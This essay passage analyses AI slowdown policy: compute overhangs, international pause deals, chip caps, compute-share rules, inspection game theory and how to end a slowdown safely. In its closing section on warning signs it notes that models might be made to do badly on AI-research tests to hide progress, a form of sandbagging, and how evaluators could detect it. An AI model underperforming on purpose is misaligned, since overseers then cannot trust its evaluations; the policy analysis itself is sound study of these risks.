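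Davidson suggests programming reliable AI systems to bomb data centres without human approval once they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of two economies. It would also mean giving AI control of weapons, even though the plan exists because people can't yet trust AI.

A third power makes a slowdown harder to enforce. If Europe reached the frontier and put some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, neither country could stop Europe alone, so each would have to rely on its rival for its security.

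*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes at length how governments would watch and destroy each other's compute, but barely covers how they would make decisions together. This is a serious gap in a plan with such a large overhang, because disagreement over when to restart is one of the most likely ways the deal could fail.

### Capping chips instead

Davidson leans towards the opposite approach, in which governments ban new AI chips and chip factories while developers slowly improve the software. Hardly any hardware would accumulate, so if the deal collapsed, a racing company would have roughly the chips it had at the start, and building more would take years.

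A big drawback of this is that developers would have to rely on smaller and less readable models sooner. Davidson replies that people will have to learn to align such models eventually, but they might do it more safely with help from the highly capable, readable AI that Plan A would provide first.

A secret project can also steal a better algorithm much more easily than it can steal a data centre. Davidson would tighten security and favour methods that pay off only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the made-up example of a design that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a large one 4 times as efficient. A thief with few chips would gain little from it. Legitimate developers could also tailor their software to special hardware, so that it ran badly on anything else.

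He favours starting with software mainly because it keeps more options open. Nobody yet knows whether inspectors can catch violations quickly, whether secret projects can survive, or whether companies can align models they can't read. Governments could allow more chips if software scaling turned out badly, but to undo hardware scaling they would have to destroy data centres and factories worth enormous sums, and the owners would resist.

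That argument is persuasive about chips, but algorithms are even harder to get rid of, because a government that can dismantle a data centre can't make thousands of researchers forget a method. If the method reduced the number of chips needed for dangerous AI, it would also make every existing chip more dangerous. Starting with software keeps options open only if the methods don't leak, or if they need so much compute that leaks hardly matter. The evidence that much past algorithmic progress depended on scale supports Davidson on this point.

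The AI Futures Project hasn't ruled out his approach. It still answers the dry tinder problem with mutual destruction, but Davidson's impression is that the group isn't sure which route is safer. In the project's launch discussion, one participant described a similar plan in which algorithms keep improving, but more slowly because of heavy limits on chips, and guessed that in many worlds the limits alone would provide 15 to 30 more years. Someone replied that this was among about five plans that could compete with Plan A.

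On present evidence, capping chips looks better for anyone who mainly worries that the deal will collapse. Plan A looks better for anyone who expects the deal to hold and sees unreadable models as the bigger danger. Governments could also combine the two by letting compute grow, but much more slowly than in the early years of Plan A.

### A treaty that restricts chips and research

Both plans let some input grow. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty that would restrict large training runs and research towards superintelligence until people could build it safely. The AI Futures Project includes a version of this as Plan S. One of its members said in the launch discussion that Plan S might be better than Plan A.

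If researchers stop looking for better methods, they build up a smaller stock of known but unused ones. Undiscovered methods remain, though, and AI researchers might find them quickly if the treaty failed. The size of the hardware overhang depends on how strictly the treaty limits new chips.

The drafters admit that the drawbacks are serious, but they still think racing is worse. The world would give up useful AI, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections could leak secrets, industry and financial markets would suffer, and the powers needed for enforcement could help an authoritarian government.

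The hardest part is controlling ideas. A participant in the launch discussion wanted governments to punish researchers for sharing advances, so that nobody could publish an algorithm that needs few chips. Another pointed out that if officials from both countries watched secret research together and the researchers found such an algorithm, both governments would know it and each could run it covertly. The deal would then hold only if each feared misaligned AI enough to refuse to use the algorithm, even while suspecting that the other was using it.

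Plan A's openness has its own weakness, because an efficient new algorithm would become public in a world full of chips. A comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* replies that breakthroughs needing far less than frontier compute have been rare, and that Plan A wouldn't obviously lead to more effort to find them. That makes the danger less likely but no less severe. None of these designs deals well with the kind of algorithm Byrnes expects.

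### Domestic rules and when they slow progress

A government that can't get an international agreement can still restrict its own companies for perhaps a year before a rival catches up. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with the simplest rule, which requires companies to use all their compute to serve customers. This amounts to a pause, and the group sees it as a stopgap, partly because companies might generate training data and store it for later.

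The next step could be to require companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Regulators may struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish nearly everything they did with the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. The safety share would start at about 5 percent and rise once the publication rules worked. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data. Otherwise an outside firm could do their research for them while counting as a customer.

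The alternative to minimum shares is a rule that a company may use a model for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then usually get each model before the company could use it for research, which would give society more time to respond. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself would have less reason to object, because if they are right, a nine-month-old model would be almost as good as a new one.

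The most ambitious option is a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would keep it below roughly 1 percent a month. The group admits this is enormously high. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. But a ceiling rewards a company for using safer methods, whereas minimum shares slow careful and careless companies equally.

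Amodei's "speed limit" of November 2026 is a shorter version of the lag, a wait of 60 to 90 days, though a government agency could make it much longer. Lifland likes the approach but wants a longer period. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls Anthropic's 14-day trial hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically, that AI needs six more generations to reach dangerous levels, in which case six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks. The real delay would be shorter, because research continues with the older model.

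These rules slow different parts of takeoff. The table applies them to Gan's 18-month scenario and shows how fast capability research would go, compared with no rule, at two points on the full-speed path. The figures follow from Gan's equations.

| Rule | Speed at month 9 | Speed at month 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Research gets 5% of compute instead of 50% | 32% | 32% |
| 90-day wait | 83% | 31% |
| Nine-month lag | 66% | 15% |

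The share rule adds most of its time early because the early stages were already slow. By the same equations, it stretches takeoff from 18 months to 33, and about 14 of the 15 extra months come in the lower half of the capability range. A lag works mostly at the end, when a nine-month-old model is far behind. A risk ceiling also works late, since it does nothing until the danger reaches the limit. Gan's version wouldn't affect a full-speed takeoff until about month 13.

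The AI Futures Project would prefer most of the delay to come late, when models are most dangerous and also most useful for safety research. *Agreements Have a Clock* shows how this can backfire. If the leading country is the only one developing frontier AI, Gan's risk ceiling cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, and the lag cuts it to 68 percent. But if a rival six months behind keeps racing, the world's risk rises from 80 percent to 97 percent under the ceiling and 87 percent under the lag. The leader waits at a dangerous level while the rival catches up, and then both have very capable, poorly controlled AI. Giving 5 percent of compute to capability research and 25 percent to safety lowers the world's risk to 41 percent.

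Those figures assume that the danger ends as soon as either country completes takeoff. If each country's AI stays dangerous until that country completes its own takeoff, the risk is 99 percent without any rule, 86 percent with the shares, 97 percent with the lag, and still 99 percent with the ceiling. A government acting alone should therefore be wary of rules that slow only the last stage. Such rules make much more sense if the rival accepts them too.

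The AI Futures Project has moved in this direction. In August it thought a well-run risk ceiling would be ideal, but by December Lifland cited its newer view that such a ceiling isn't the right way to slow AI at present. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes independently checked reports on how companies use their compute, followed by a cap on the share that goes to capability research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They expect that to be too little to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would have to use the year to agree on something more durable.

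### How long an agreement can last while compute grows

An international agreement also gets harder to maintain if chips accumulate. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Suppose both countries stop, but their compute keeps doubling every six months. After a one-year pause, a follower that started cheating would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years only 5.74. The gap between their best models would look the same throughout the pause, but the leader would have less time to notice the cheating and respond.

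To see when the agreement breaks down, Gan gives each outcome a value. A country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if both race. Cheating pays unless the chance of getting caught in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 percent. If inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month and have *w* months to do so, the chance of catching it is

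1 − e^(−*mw*)

This reaches 32 percent when *m* × *w* is 0.383. At the start, when the window is 12 months, inspectors need a rate of 0.032 a month, or one discovery every 31 months on average. As the window shrinks, they have to find cheating faster, which costs more.

Each country gains 1.5 from pausing together instead of racing, so it won't pay more than that for inspections. At Gan's assumed price of 27 for each unit of *m*, it will pay for at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056 discoveries a month. The agreement therefore needs a window of at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below that at month 18.9. After that, inspections could still deter cheating, but neither country would think them worth the price.

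| Change to the example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| Both do the same safety research, and inspectors can verify it | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Verified safety research helps by making cooperation safer, so both countries have more to lose by cheating, but it doesn't give either more time to respond. Cheaper inspections help more in this example, although the size of both gains comes from Gan's assumptions.

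Slower growth in chips would help too. If compute stopped growing, the window would never shrink below 12 months, which is another argument for Davidson's cap. The later years of Plan A also look better than the early ones, because compute then grows only 1.3- to 2-fold a year, compared with fourfold in Gan's example. At around 1.6-fold, the window would shrink about a third as fast. By rough extrapolation, cooperation would last almost five years, or nearly the whole of Plan A's planned pause.

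However, Plan A also makes the two countries more alike, which shortens the window. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months from the start, even if it was six months behind. Cooperation could then begin only if inspections were much cheaper. Davidson worries that the chips and knowledge China gains under Plan A would leave it better placed to win a race if the deal failed.

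The dates are illustrative because Gan chose the values without evidence of what governments want. With the takeoff scenario's 75 percent risk instead of milder figures, cooperation works only from about month 6 to month 10. Before then, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart after catching a cheater, so its threat to restart isn't believable. Deterrence can also be inadequate even when it works as designed, because inspections that barely make cheating unprofitable would miss 68 percent of attempts until it was too late. Governments worried about survival would want to catch many more attempts and would have to pay for better inspections.

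### Ending a slowdown in steps

The table below compares what would happen if each restriction disappeared overnight.

| Slowdown | What has accumulated | What could happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100 times the compute by 2033 and 10,000 times by 2040, plus banned methods | Many companies and countries could use both at once |
| Chip cap, software allowed | Few chips and few unused methods | Compute grows only as factories get built |
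| Treaty on training and research | Undiscovered methods, and any chips it allowed | AI researchers could search for the methods quickly |
| 5% research share | Ten times the research compute, however long the rule lasted | Research goes about three times as fast |
| Nine-month lag | Nine months of better models | Companies can use their newest models for research at once |
| Risk ceiling | Whatever companies were holding back | Depends on how long the ceiling had held them back |

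The share rule and the lag have an advantage over a halt that is easy to miss, because the amount they hold back doesn't keep growing relative to what companies already use. Under a 5 percent share, research compute still grows with the company's total. Lifting the rule after five years would increase it tenfold, just as lifting it after one year would. A halt becomes riskier to end with every year that chips accumulate. (The share rule doesn't stop progress, of course, so it also buys less time.)

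Regulators could lift a share rule in steps, from 5 percent to 10, then 20, then 40. Under Gan's square-root relationship, each doubling would make research about 1.4 times as fast. Regulators could also shorten a nine-month lag to six months and then to three. After each step, companies would train a new model and outsiders would test it, and regulators would take the next step only if last year's safety methods still worked. If something went wrong, they could return to the previous share much more easily than they could take away chips.

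Ending a halt gradually can take longer than the halt itself. Suppose a three-year halt leaves companies able to do training runs 11 times as large as their last ones. Regulators then let the largest runs grow fivefold a year, the normal pace, while the stock of chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. The overhang halves each year, so companies need about three and a half years to use it up. If the chip stock stopped growing during the exit, they would need about a year and a half. A plan for ending a halt should therefore limit new chips as well as the size of training runs.

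Few governments would keep to such a schedule if they thought a rival was skipping steps. Gan suggests setting a restart date in advance, before a cheater could catch up, or requiring inspectors to detect violations faster as the pause goes on. A detection time that is short enough at the start can be too long later. For example, if the follower starts cheating in month 12, it will catch up in 8.6 months, so inspectors who take ten months to notice will be too late.

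Countries could also agree to a series of short pauses and inspect each other thoroughly before renewing. A six-month pause would end before a cheater caught up, at least during the first year or so. But if inspectors missed a secret project at one renewal, its progress would carry over into the next pause, so renewing without real inspections would make countries feel safer than they were.

Lifland would combine several of these designs. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a deal such as Plan A or Plan S. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. A short pause followed by a share rule would suit this approach, because it would give negotiators time while keeping the overhang fairly small. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but his speed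 limit could be the first step on a similar path.

### Signs that a slowdown is failing

Several signs would warn that the overhang is growing faster than planned. The simplest is that total compute grows much faster than the amount companies may use for frontier research. Chips might also leave factories without turning up in any declared data centre, or companies might stockpile training data they have no permitted use for. If the models companies train each year at a fixed size improve faster than expected, methods are accumulating too. Companies might hide this progress by making their models do badly on tests of AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks evaluators could probably catch them by training the models further on such tasks and by having AI auditors review the company's research.

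Other signs concern the agreement itself. Inspectors should regularly stage mock violations and measure how long detection takes. If that time plus the time needed to restart research comes close to the follower's catch-up time, the agreement no longer protects anyone, even if both sides are still obeying it. A new country reaching the frontier would be another reason to renegotiate, as would a government repeatedly postponing tests of the mechanism for shutting down its chips.

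Failures of domestic rules can be harder to notice. Published "safety" research might keep making models more capable, or a company's outside customers might turn out to be doing AI research for it. Risk assessors might lower their estimates without new evidence just before a profitable release. Regulators who see these signs early can tighten the rule or begin a planned exit while the build-up is still small. If they wait until a rival is about to overtake, they will probably have to release everything at once.
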